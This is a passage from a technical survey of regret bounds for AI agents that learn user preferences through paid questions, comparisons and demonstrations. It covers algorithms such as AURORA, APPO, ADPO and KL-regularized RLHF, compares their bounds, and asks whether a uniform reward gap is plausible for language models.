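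These rates fit the general classification described in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2015), in which the worst-case regret of a partial monitoring problem is zero, or grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, like $T^{2/3}$, or like $T$. The agent's worst-case regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ when each question adds a fixed amount of regret, and like $T$ when the assistant can only ask "A or B?" and $\theta_2$ or $\theta_3$ may be true.

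### Plans for an unknown gap

A designer who has the whole list and knows the link function can calculate the gaps. But the list may be too long to check, or the designer may not know how strongly the user's answers depend on the rewards.

One option is to fix the number of questions without reference to the gap. After $n$ answers, the chance that the majority is wrong is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\Delta\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying this by $\Delta$ and maximising over the gap gives about $0.17/\sqrt{n}$, so regret is at most about

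$$cn + \frac{0.17\,T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This is smallest at $n = (0.085\,T/c)^{2/3}$, or about 142 questions at 10,000 rounds. An odd number avoids ties, so the last column of the table uses 141. The largest entry in that column is 211, the same as for the agent that knows the gap. Not knowing the gap therefore doesn't raise the worst-case regret, but it does raise regret when the gap is very small or very large.

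In a bandit, an unknown gap raises regret more when the learner fixes the length of exploration in advance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that trying each of two arms $T^{2/3}$ times and then committing to one has regret of at most $2T^{2/3}$, whatever the gap. Over a million rounds, this bound is 20,000, compared with about 2,500 for a learner that knows the gap.

The agent can also let the answers determine when it stops. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that when observing rewards is costly, an agent can minimise regret by making all its requests in an initial phase. The length of that phase can still depend on the answers. Suppose the agent stops as soon as the share of "A" answers differs from one half by more than

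$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T^2)}{2n}}.$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed share is ever this far from the user's true probability is at most $1/T$, so the agent rarely stops on the wrong action. It typically stops after about $2\ln(2T^2)/\Delta^2$ answers. With a million rounds, that is about 230 answers for a gap of 0.5 and 1,420 for a gap of 0.2. The fixed length is about 3,070 for both gaps.

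However, with a gap of 0.01 this agent would ask more than 560,000 questions and incur far more regret than if it chose at random. It therefore needs a limit on its questions, and the fixed length is a natural choice. With this limit, regret is of the order of $c\ln(T)/\Delta^2$ or $T^{2/3}$, whichever is smaller. At 10,000 rounds the test seldom helps, because it needs about 150 answers even when the gap is 0.5. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Partial Monitoring* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda, 2022) proves a similar pair of guarantees, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of problems.

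The agent doesn't have to run the test after every answer. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes successive elimination, a bandit algorithm that works in stages. At each stage the learner looks for a difference half as large as before, which takes about four times as many observations. The last stage uses roughly three quarters of all the observations, so the learner wastes only about a quarter of them on earlier, wrong guesses about the gap.

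### Setting a tolerance

With a long list of hypotheses, some pair is almost certain to have a tiny gap. The designer can choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and treat two hypotheses as equivalent if the best action for each loses at most $\varepsilon$ under the other. The agent then has to separate only pairs that aren't equivalent. With the linear link, asking the user to compare the best action for each hypothesis in such a pair separates the pair by at least $\varepsilon/2$.

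If the agent settles on a hypothesis equivalent to the true one, it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in each later round, or $\varepsilon T$ in total. A tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 10,000 over a million. The actual loss is usually lower, because an agent that has asked enough to detect a difference of $\varepsilon$ will often detect slightly smaller differences too. The bound is linear in $T$ if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the horizon grows, and returns to $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$.

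When the horizon is short, the fixed length is simple and hard to improve on in the worst case. When the horizon is long and the gap may be large, the sequential test with a limit can save many questions. A tolerance makes most sense when the designer can say how large a loss the user would accept.

### What happens if the designer assumes the wrong gap

Assuming too small a gap wastes questions, but regret remains logarithmic. Assuming too large a gap is worse. Suppose the plan uses $(2/\Delta_0^2)\ln(2T)$ questions for an assumed gap $\Delta_0$, while the true gap is $\Delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the chance of a wrong action by a constant times

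$$(2T)^{-(\Delta/\Delta_0)^2}.$$

If the assumed gap is right, this chance is of order $1/T$. If the assumed gap is twice the true gap, the chance falls only like $T^{-1/4}$ and the regret bound grows like $T^{3/4}$. If it is ten times the true gap, the bound grows like $T^{0.99}$, which is almost linear.

For example, suppose the designer assumes a gap of 0.2 and the true gap is 0.02. For a million rounds, the plan calls for 726 questions, and the majority answer is wrong about 30% of the time. For 100 million rounds, it calls for 956 questions, and the majority answer still leads to the wrong action about 27% of the time. The expected regret at that length is about 537,000, compared with about 48,000 if the designer had assumed the right gap.

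Acting doesn't reveal this mistake, but the user's answers can be a sign of it. With a gap of 0.2, the user should answer "A" either 60% or 40% of the time. A share of 51% after 726 questions would be almost five standard errors from 60%, the nearer prediction.

### Demonstrations when the agent surprises the user

All these rates are for noisy comparisons, but a user who shows the agent what to do can provide far more information. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that carries out a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward, such as for parking a car in a tight space, and the person has an unknown reward that applies to every task, such as for courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a way of acting. If the proposal would earn over $\varepsilon$ less than the best behaviour, the person is surprised and demonstrates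 the best behaviour.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every unknown reward still possible, described by $d$ numbers between $-1$ and 1, and acts as if the true reward were at its centre. Each surprise shows which side of a plane through the centre the true reward lies on, so the agent can discard the other half and draw a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. Rewards very close to the true one always survive, because they would not have led to a loss above $\varepsilon$. This limits how far the ellipsoid can shrink, and the number of surprises is at most

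$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $d = 3$, this is about 102 surprises for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 157 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With noisy comparisons, a tenfold smaller tolerance would need a hundred times as many answers. Amin and colleagues also prove that on the order of $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ surprises are unavoidable when the agent can't choose its tasks.

Setting $\varepsilon = 1/T$ makes the losses that cause no surprise add up to at most 1. Regret then grows like $d^2 \ln(dT)$, with no assumption about the gap. But with a million rounds, the person must notice a loss of one part in a million. Amin and colleagues argue that a loss the person fails to notice should not count as a mistake. That is reasonable for a single task, but many unnoticed losses can add up.

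The result also depends on complete demonstrations. If the person shows only single runs, which can vary by chance, the bound on mistakes is of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance $1/\varepsilon^2$ against $\varepsilon T$ again gives regret that scales as $T^{2/3}$.

### Seeing the user's best action in every round

If the user shows a best action after every round at no cost, an agent with a finite list of candidate rewards makes few mistakes, however small the gap is. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions with several correct answers, such as a mathematical problem with many valid proofs. The agent sees one correct answer but never learns whether its own was also correct.

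*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gives a rule that becomes very simple for a finite list. Each of the $N$ hypotheses starts with weight $1/N$. For each action, the agent adds up the weights of the hypotheses under which that action is best, then takes the action with the largest total. When the user shows an action, the agent deletes every hypothesis under which that action isn't best. It then doubles the weight of each remaining hypothesis under which the agent's own action was not best.

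The agent's action had at least as much support as the user's, so the deleted weight is at least as large as the added weight, and the total never rises above 1. The true hypothesis is never deleted, and its weight doubles at every mistake. After $M$ mistakes it has weight $2^M/N$, so

$$M \le \log_2 N.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses the agent makes at most nine mistakes, even if contexts change from round to round and some actions are almost tied.

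The agent can wait to ask for a demonstration until the remaining hypotheses disagree about the best action. If each hypothesis has a single best action in every context, each demonstration then rules out at least one hypothesis. If each demonstration adds $c$ to the agent's regret, the total regret is at most $c(N-1)$, regardless of the gap or the horizon.

The same kind of feedback works for some continuous families of rewards. In online inverse linear optimization, the user's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ attributes with unknown weights. The agent recommends an action from a menu that changes each round, then sees the user's best choice. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to a medical resident who learns by watching an experienced physician choose treatments.

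Early algorithms for this problem had regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, and later ones reached $d\ln T$. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) report that earlier work obtained a finite bound of order $1/\Delta^2$ by assuming a gap in every round. They remove this assumption for menus with a certain exchange structure, such as all ways of choosing five items from a catalogue. For these menus, a choice is best exactly when no single swap improves it. Each observed choice therefore reveals which attributes have larger weights than others, and the agent needs only the order of the weights. The regret is then of order $d \ln d$ at any horizon.

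Dewasurendra removes the restriction on menus. With one tolerance $\varepsilon$, the voting argument gives a bound of $\log_2 \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon) + 2T\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ is the number of candidate rewards needed to approximate the whole family to within $\varepsilon$. Even the best choice of $\varepsilon$ leaves a term of order $d\ln T$. Dewasurendra avoids this term by combining the votes of candidates at every level of accuracy. The number of rounds with a loss above $2^{-j}$ then grows only in proportion to $dj$. Each further level halves the loss, so the total stays of order $d$ however long the agent acts.

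This vote takes on the order of $T^{\Theta(d)}$ steps per round, which is impractical beyond very small problems. Cai and colleagues obtain the same order of regret with about $d^2$ steps and one optimisation over the menu per round. For ten attributes, with weights and actions of length at most 1, their regret bound is about 208 at every horizon, and Dewasurendra's is about 98. An automated system based on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main proof for Cai and colleagues, who then checked it.

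### Why exact answers matter more than detailed ones

The gap disappears from these bounds mainly because the user always shows an exactly optimal action, though a demonstration also carries more detail than a comparison. Comparisons with the usual noise would not remove the gap, even with no penalty for asking. The earlier limit of about $4/\Delta^2$ wrong rounds, each with a loss of $\Delta$, keeps regret below the smaller of $\Delta T$ and $4/\Delta$. For the worst gap, this bound is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

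Bounds for imperfect demonstrations show the same dependence. Dewasurendra adds the total loss from the user's mistakes to the regret bound. If the user in the two-hypothesis list chose according to the linear link, a small gap would make this loss almost $\Delta T/2$, which is what the agent would lose by choosing at random.

Occasional errors are easier to handle. Oki and Sakaue prove that, for their menus, regret is of order $(C+1)\,d\ln d$ if at most $C$ demonstrations are wrong, and the agent does not need to know $C$. Their algorithm records which attributes appear to have larger weights than others. If these comparisons form a cycle, at least one demonstration must have been wrong, so the agent starts again.

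Cai and colleagues have a smaller bound, of order $d + C$, where $C$ now measures the total size of the errors, but their agent needs an upper limit on $C$ in advance. Its steps shrink so quickly that its estimate can move only a limited distance in total. Underestimating $C$ is as dangerous as overestimating the gap, because errors can push the estimate so far from the truth that it can't get back even if every later demonstration is correct, and regret then grows linearly.

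### Feedback whose meaning the agent must learn

Feedback can also be less informative than a comparison. In interaction-grounded learning, the agent acts and sees a reaction, such as a gesture or a comment, but doesn't know which reactions mean success. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows a reaction's meaning to vary with the context, since users may react differently to the same success. The reward is 0 or 1, and the agent has finite lists of possible reward functions and possible ways to interpret the reactions.

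Without a further assumption, the agent couldn't tell success from failure, because the reactions would make equal sense if the two were swapped. Zhang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the actions succeed on average and that at least one has a sufficiently high chance of success. If exactly one of ten actions is right and the agent acts at random, a reaction to success can follow only that action, while a reaction to failure can follow any of the other nine. The agent can therefore learn to guess from the reaction which action it took, and reactions that make the guess easy are signs of success.

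In one algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, the agent chooses actions at random for a number of rounds proportional to $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. It uses half of these rounds to learn what the reactions mean and the other half to choose a policy, which it then follows. They prove regret of order $T^{2/3}$, again up to a logarithmic factor, without assuming a gap between the best action and the runner-up. Each random action can lose a fixed amount of reward, just as each question to the user does, so the agent must balance learning and acting in the same way. This is an upper bound, and a better algorithm might have regret that grows more slowly.

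## Extending the guarantee to many contexts and to language models

A language model rarely receives the same prompt twice, and it has too many possible responses to list. It has to use what a user said about one prompt to predict what the user wants from another. Most of the published guarantees for this case still depend on a gap, but they replace $\ln N$, the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, with a measure of how much an answer about one prompt reveals about the others.

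### What replaces the length of the list

The simplest measure is the feature dimension $d$. Suppose $d$ known numbers, written $\phi(x,a)$, describe action $a$ in context $x$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $\theta$:

$$r(x,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,a) \rangle.$$

The report assistant might describe each report by its length, its number of charts and its formality, so $d = 3$. An answer about a team report then also helps with board reports, because the same three weights apply to both. If the designer allows ten values for each weight, there are $N = 10^d$ hypotheses and $\ln N$ is about $2.3d$, which is why $d$ can take the place of $\ln N$. Without shared features, the assistant needs a separate number for every combination of report and format. Five kinds of report and three formats give $d = 15$, and the assistant learns nothing about the other kinds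 from an answer about one.

Rewards that aren't weighted sums need a more general measure. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), use the eluder dimension, an idea of Russo and Van Roy. Let $f(x,a,b)$ be a candidate for how strongly the user prefers $a$ to $b$ in context $x$, such as the difference in reward. A new comparison $z$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier comparisons $z_1, \dots, z_n$ if there are two candidates $f$ and $f'$ with

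$$\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(f(z_i) - f'(z_i)\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad f(z) - f'(z) > \varepsilon.$$

A new comparison is independent of the earlier ones, at a given scale, if two candidate rewards nearly agree on all the earlier comparisons but still disagree about the new one. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every comparison is independent of all those before it, at one common scale of at least $\varepsilon$.

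For example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of report. The user prefers format A for all of them, except possibly one for which B is better, and the better format's reward is always 0.5 higher. There are 1,001 hypotheses, so $\ln N$ is only 6.9. But two hypotheses can agree on every kind of report seen so far and differ on the next, so the eluder dimension is 1,000 for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. If the user could say which half of the kinds contained the exception, ten reliable answers would find it. But an agent that can only compare formats for the current report may have to ask about every kind.

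An infinite class can have a much smaller dimension. Suppose the user's preference in each comparison is $wz$, where $w$ is an unknown weight between $-1$ and 1 and $z$ is a known number between 0 and 1. A comparison is independent of the earlier ones only if its $z^2$ exceeds the sum of their $z^2$ values. Each independent comparison therefore at least doubles the sum, and since $z^2$ cannot exceed 1, the sequence must soon end. At scale 0.1 it has at most 10 comparisons, and halving the scale raises that limit by two.

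### Asking only when the remaining candidates disagree

In each round, AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, receives a context that an adversary may have chosen. It picks two actions and decides whether to ask the user which is better. Unlike the report assistant, it can ask and act in the same round. Its regret is the sum of the losses from both actions, and its questions are counted separately.

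The agent sums the squared differences between each candidate $f$'s predictions and its own past predictions on the comparisons it asked about, and keeps $f$ if the sum is at most a threshold $\beta$. It then finds the best action under each remaining candidate. If the best action is the same for all of them, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise it asks the user to compare two of these best actions. At first it draws the two at random. Once its estimated total loss passes a limit of order $\sqrt{T}$, it favours actions with high estimated rewards.

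The gap $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other, over all contexts, under the user's true preferences. The best action must be unique in every context, but the agent doesn't need to know $\Delta$. Suppose $a$ is the best action under the true candidate, and a different action $b$ is best under another remaining candidate. Under the true candidate, $a$ beats $b$ by at least $\Delta$. Under the other, $a$ doesn't beat $b$ at all, so the two candidates differ by at least $\Delta$ when comparing $a$ with $b$. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen, and therefore how many questions the agent asks.

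For $A$ actions, with $d_E$ the eluder dimension at scale $\Delta$, the bounds are

$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\!\left(\min\left\{\sqrt{AT\beta},\; \frac{A^2\beta^2 d_E}{\Delta}\right\}\right), \qquad \text{questions} = \tilde O\!\left(\min\left\{T,\; \frac{A^3\beta^3 d_E^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}\right).$$

The tilde hides logarithms. The threshold $\beta$ grows like $\ln N$ for a finite list and like $d$ for weighted sums.

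The first term in each minimum holds even without a gap, but the agent may then ask in all $T$ rounds. If each answer costs $c$, the total is $cT$, so the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for paid questions. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ needs on the order of $T$ questions on some problem with a gap of $\sqrt{A/T}$.

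The constants are far too large for the report example. With the linear link, 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem sets $\beta$ to at least 2,890. If $\theta_1$ is true and the agent already predicts the answers well, each "A or B?" question adds only 0.25 to the sum that counts against $\theta_2$. The agent would need more than 11,000 questions to drop $\theta_2$, so it would ask in all 10,000 rounds. The sequential likelihood-ratio test needed only about 100 questions. A smaller threshold would probably work better in practice, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

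Selective sampling means deciding case by case whether to ask for a label. Sekhari and colleagues also apply it to imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task of $H$ steps from an expert. Their second algorithm, AURORAE, runs a copy of AURORA for each step. When the remaining candidates disagree, it asks the expert which of two actions would lead to more reward if the expert took over afterwards. The regret bound is $H$ times the bound for AURORA, minus a term for how far the agent can outperform the expert.

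That last term matters because experts can often recognise a better move than the one they would have made. If every step of a ten-step task has an action worth at least 0.05 more than the expert's usual choice, the agent will eventually beat the expert by at least 0.5 per attempt on average. DAgger, an older method that copies the expert's actions, has no such guarantee.

### APPO and its bound without the number of actions

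AURORA's bounds grow with the number of actions. For a language model, each possible reply is an action, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ replies of 100 words, so these bounds are useless. APPO, an algorithm by Ji and colleagues, has bounds that depend on the feature dimension $d$ instead.

The agent draws a comparison action at random, then chooses the action that might beat it by the most, given the uncertainty in its estimates. It measures its uncertainty about this pair by how much the pair's features differ from those of the pairs it has already asked about. If this uncertainty is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, the agent acts without asking and leaves its policy unchanged. Otherwise it replaces the chosen action with one drawn from its current policy, asks the user to compare the pair, and updates both its estimate and its policy. The regret counts only the chosen action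 or its replacement, not the comparison action. Ji and colleagues justify this by assuming that users keep the response they prefer.

The gap $\Delta$ is again a property of the true reward over all contexts, though here several actions may tie for best. The agent sets $\Gamma$ low enough that any action it takes without asking loses less than $\Delta$. Every suboptimal action loses at least $\Delta$, so those rounds add no regret. The number of rounds with a question is of order $d/\Gamma^2$, and $\Gamma$ is of order $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, so the agent asks on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ questions. Regret over $n$ such rounds grows like $d\sqrt{n}$, which gives a total of order $d^2/\Delta$.

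With $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this means about 10,000 questions and a regret of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each question counted as 0.5 units of regret, the questions would add 5,000, bringing the total to 6,000.

Neither bound contains $T$, although the earlier lower bound showed that an agent with low regret for every user needs about $\ln T$ questions. The results are consistent because APPO's bounds hold with probability $1-\delta$ for a fixed $\delta$, and regret can grow linearly in the remaining cases. To keep expected regret low at every horizon, the agent has to set $\delta$ to about $1/T$, which makes $\ln T$ appear in both bounds.

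The agent also has to know $\Delta$ in advance to set $\Gamma$. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. Too large a value is as dangerous here as for a finite list.

### ADPO's experiments with stored labels

ADPO is a practical version of APPO for language models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, and uses the logarithm of this ratio, times a constant, as the reward.

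ADPO queries a label when the rewards of the two responses differ by less than $\Gamma$. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. In the main experiment $\Gamma$ is 1.5, which under Bradley-Terry means ADPO queries whenever the model's preferred response has a predicted chance of winning below 82%. One formula in the paper swaps the two cases, but the text and the reported query counts match the rule given here.

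In 2024, Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a version of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, that had not yet been trained on preferences. The dataset held about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses and a stored label, which they describe as a human preference. A "query" meant looking up the stored label, so the experiment involved no live users. The scores come from six standard benchmarks.

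| Training | Labels used | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 58.28 | 40.36 | 76.40 | 27.90 | 80.72 | 60.10 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 60.24 | 41.41 | 77.27 | 30.17 | 82.28 | 60.23 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full | 62,000 | 60.58 | 41.88 | 77.19 | 29.72 | 82.34 | 60.22 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 61.26 | 45.52 | 76.64 | 28.51 | 83.21 | 58.89 | 59.01 |

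ADPO has the highest average score and uses about half the labels. But ordinary DPO loses only 0.06 points when it stops after 35,700 labels, so the second half of the dataset added very little. ADPO's advantage over full DPO comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages 0.31 points less than DPO, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is below the starting model's.

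The threshold also matters. With $\Gamma = 1.0$, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but its score on GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems, fell to 20.39, below the starting model's 27.90. When the model skipped confident pairs instead of labeling them itself, the average dropped to between 58.44 and 58.50, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. These pseudo-labels therefore account for much of the gain, and APPO has no equivalent. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to ADPO. The experiment supports the idea that a model can skip many labels, but it did not measure regret or a gap.

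### Logarithmic regret without a gap

Preference training usually includes a penalty that keeps the language model close to the one it started from. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the new one, training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts $x$. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and a larger $\eta$ makes the penalty weaker. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,a)}$. KL-regularized regret is the shortfall in this objective compared with that policy.

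*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhao and colleagues (2025) with proving that this kind of regret can grow logarithmically online, and extends the result to a broad family of other penalties. The agent draws its comparisons from its current and previous policies, much as Li and Yan's does, and gets a free label in every round. The theorem assumes a finite list of rewards that includes the true one, but does not require a gap.

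The penalty reduces the loss from small estimation errors. If the agent misjudges the rewards by a small amount $e$, its policy shifts slightly from the best one and the objective falls by an amount of order $\eta e^2$. An agent that always took the response with the highest estimated reward could lose an amount of order $e$. Since estimation errors shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\ln T$ with the penalty, but could grow like $\sqrt{T}$ for the agent that always takes the highest estimate.

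The bound of Wu and colleagues multiplies $\ln(NT/\delta)$ by a version of the eluder dimension. For weighted sums, that dimension can grow like $\ln T$, in which case the bound grows like $(\ln T)^2$.

A policy can have zero regularized regret and still often give the user the worse response. Suppose $\theta_1$ is true, the assistant chooses only between formats A and B, and the original model uses each half the time. With $\eta = 1$, the best regularized policy still chooses B 43% of the time. Its regularized regret is zero, but the user loses 0.128 in expected reward per round, or about 1,280 over 10,000 rounds. With $\eta = 10$, the total loss falls to about 142.

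However, a weaker penalty can make learning much harder to guarantee. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, list an earlier bound for greedy sampling, in which the agent follows its current estimate. That bound contains the factor $e^{9\eta}$, which is about 8,000 at $\eta = 1$ and 66 million at $\eta = 2$. Lee and colleagues obtain a bound of order $\eta d^4 (\ln T)^2$, without the exponential factor. They assume that the agent knows how to sample responses so that every feature varies enough.

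Their result also covers users who prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can describe such preferences, and none of the three responses is best. The agent aims for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat more than half the time, adjusted for the penalty. Regret measures how far the agent's policy is from that standard.

### Counting only the top-ranked response

Kang studies greedy training with the same KL penalty but measures what it learns by temperature-zero regret, the loss from always choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. If a uniform margin holds for every candidate reward, this regret stays bounded however long online training runs, because comparisons keep arriving and the learner gives up nothing to get them. For a fixed set of $n$ comparisons, the expected loss falls exponentially in $n$.

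This measure does not count the responses that users see during training, which the agent still draws at random from its regularized policy. That is harmless when annotators supply the comparisons during development, but in normal use the user in the two-format example keeps receiving the worse format 43% of the time at $\eta = 1$.

The proven limit is also much larger than what the simulation suggests. With two responses per comparison, rewards between $-1$ and 1, and $\eta = 1$, the formula gives a limit more than two million times the largest possible loss in a round. The limit grows like $e^{8\eta}$.

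In Kang's simulation, the average loss fell to almost zero before round 100 for $\eta$ of 1, 2 and 3. Each setting had 50 runs of 200 rounds, with simulated labels. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the average loss over 200 runs better than a curve proportional to $1/n$, with $R^2$ of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale. Both versions used the problem selected for its gap, so they show that learning is fast where a gap exists, but not how common such gaps are.

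### Several users, and one user with several aims

A single reward function can also fail because feedback comes from several people. Yang, Chen and Sanghavi, in *PRISM* (2026), consider a learner that shows a set of $k$ items from a catalogue of $n$ and observes a reward for each item shown. The rewards can depend on the rest of the set and can contradict one another. Under an assumption they call structural monotonicity, which many common models of choice satisfy, a simple optimistic algorithm has regret of order

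$$\min\left\{\frac{k^3 n \ln T}{\varepsilon},\; k^2\sqrt{nT\ln T}\right\}.$$

In this bound, $\varepsilon$ appears where an ordinary bandit bound has the gap. Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $n \ln T/\varepsilon$. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $k^3$, which is 125 for sets of five. Logarithmic regret is therefore possible even with inconsistent feedback, but this learner sees a reward for every item, while the report assistant sees none.

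*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a user's comparisons with automatic scores. Its method, MPG-DPO, scores responses on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Each choice the user makes shows which trade-offs they accept.

For example, suppose a user has accepted a loss of 0.1 in clarity for a gain of 0.3 in correctness, and has preferred greater correctness when clarity was equal. The method can then infer, without asking, that the user would accept the same loss for a gain of 0.4. It can't yet infer whether they would accept it for a gain of 0.2. For each prompt, the method generates eight responses and discards any that another response clearly beats under every weighting of the qualities still consistent with the user's choices. From the rest, it asks the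 user about the pair on which those weightings disagree most.

The gap $\Delta$ in this work is the least amount by which some undominated response beats each dominated one under every remaining weighting. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method selects a dominated response at most on the order of $(\ln T)^2/\Delta^2$ times, assuming its comparisons reveal enough about the responses that dominate the selected ones. The theorem bounds the number of bad selections, regardless of how much reward the user loses from each. Whether a selection counts as bad depends on the weightings inferred so far, so if the method has inferred the wrong weightings, the count can stay low while its responses are poor.

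The experiments used three seven-billion-parameter language models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Another language model, Kimi-K3, simulated the user by choosing between responses. With the same number of comparisons, MPG-DPO's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than those of ordinary online DPO. The standard deviation across three runs was about 0.2 points.

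In a further test of personalization, three other language models each acted as the user and graded the results. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 points, and the runs with the smallest gain varied by about 0.4. The method adapts somewhat to different automated judges, but neither test measured whether people would notice or want the change.

### Which bounds can be compared

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. The first row is the fixed plan for a finite list, for comparison.

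| Result | Setting | Feedback | Cost of answers | Gap | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | One context, finite list | Noisy answers to one question | $c$ each, part of regret | Smallest difference in answer probabilities | $(c/g^2)\ln T$ |
| AURORA | Any contexts, general class | Noisy comparisons when candidates disagree | Counted separately | Margin under the true reward, unique best action | Regret $1/\Delta$ or $\sqrt{T}$; questions $1/\Delta^2$ or $T$ |
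| APPO | Random contexts, weighted sums | Noisy comparisons when uncertain | Counted separately | Margin under the true reward, exact ties allowed | Regret $d^2/\Delta$; questions $d^2/\Delta^2$ |
| Training with a KL penalty | Random contexts, finite list | Noisy comparison every round | None | None needed | $\ln T$, regularized regret |
| Greedy training, top response only | Random contexts, compact class | Noisy comparison every round | None | Margin under every candidate reward | Bounded |
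| PRISM | Sets of $k$ items from $n$ | Reward for each item shown | None | $\varepsilon$ | $k^3 n\ln T/\varepsilon$ or $k^2\sqrt{nT\ln T}$ |
| MPG-DPO | Eight responses per prompt | Comparison and automatic scores every round | Not part of regret | Margin under every remaining weighting | $(\ln T)^2/\Delta^2$ dominated selections |

The fixed plan, AURORA and APPO can be compared once we add $c$ for every question asked in AURORA and APPO. All three then have a term with the inverse square of a gap, which dominates when the gap is small. But AURORA's regret counts both actions in a comparison, while APPO's counts only one. The two rows on penalised training use different measures for the same kind of learning, so the bounded rate isn't an improvement on the logarithmic one. PRISM's learner sees rewards, and the rate for MPG-DPO counts selections, so neither should be ranked with the others.

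### Is a uniform gap plausible for open-ended prompts?

A uniform gap is plausible when there are few actions and they differ clearly, as with three report formats. It is much less plausible for free text, because changing one word in a good answer usually makes almost no difference to its value. Some other response will therefore nearly always be almost as good as the best one.

More prompts make this worse. Suppose each prompt has 1,000 possible responses with independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best response then leads the runner-up by about 0.001 on average. Over 10,000 prompts, the smallest lead averages about $10^{-7}$, so $1/\Delta^2$ is about $10^{14}$. Real rewards aren't independent, but close variants of the same answer make near-ties more common.

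Sekhari and colleagues prove a version of their theorem that doesn't require a uniform gap. Let $T_\varepsilon$ be the number of rounds in which the best action leads by at most $\varepsilon$. The gap-dependent part of the regret bound becomes

$$\min_{\varepsilon > 0} \left\{ T_\varepsilon\,\beta + \frac{A^2\beta^2 d_E}{\varepsilon} \right\},$$

where $d_E$ is now the eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$. The agent doesn't need to know the best $\varepsilon$. Under this bound, an occasional board report on which two formats nearly tie adds only in proportion to the number of such reports, so it no longer determines the gap for every round.

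The new bound helps only if near-ties are rare. With three formats, a million rounds and $\beta = 1$, the worst-case bound $\sqrt{AT\beta}$ is about 1,730, and the new bound can be smaller only if near-ties occur in fewer than 0.2% of rounds. A larger $\beta$ lowers this limit. If the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $T_\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon T$, and the best choice of $\varepsilon$ again gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$.

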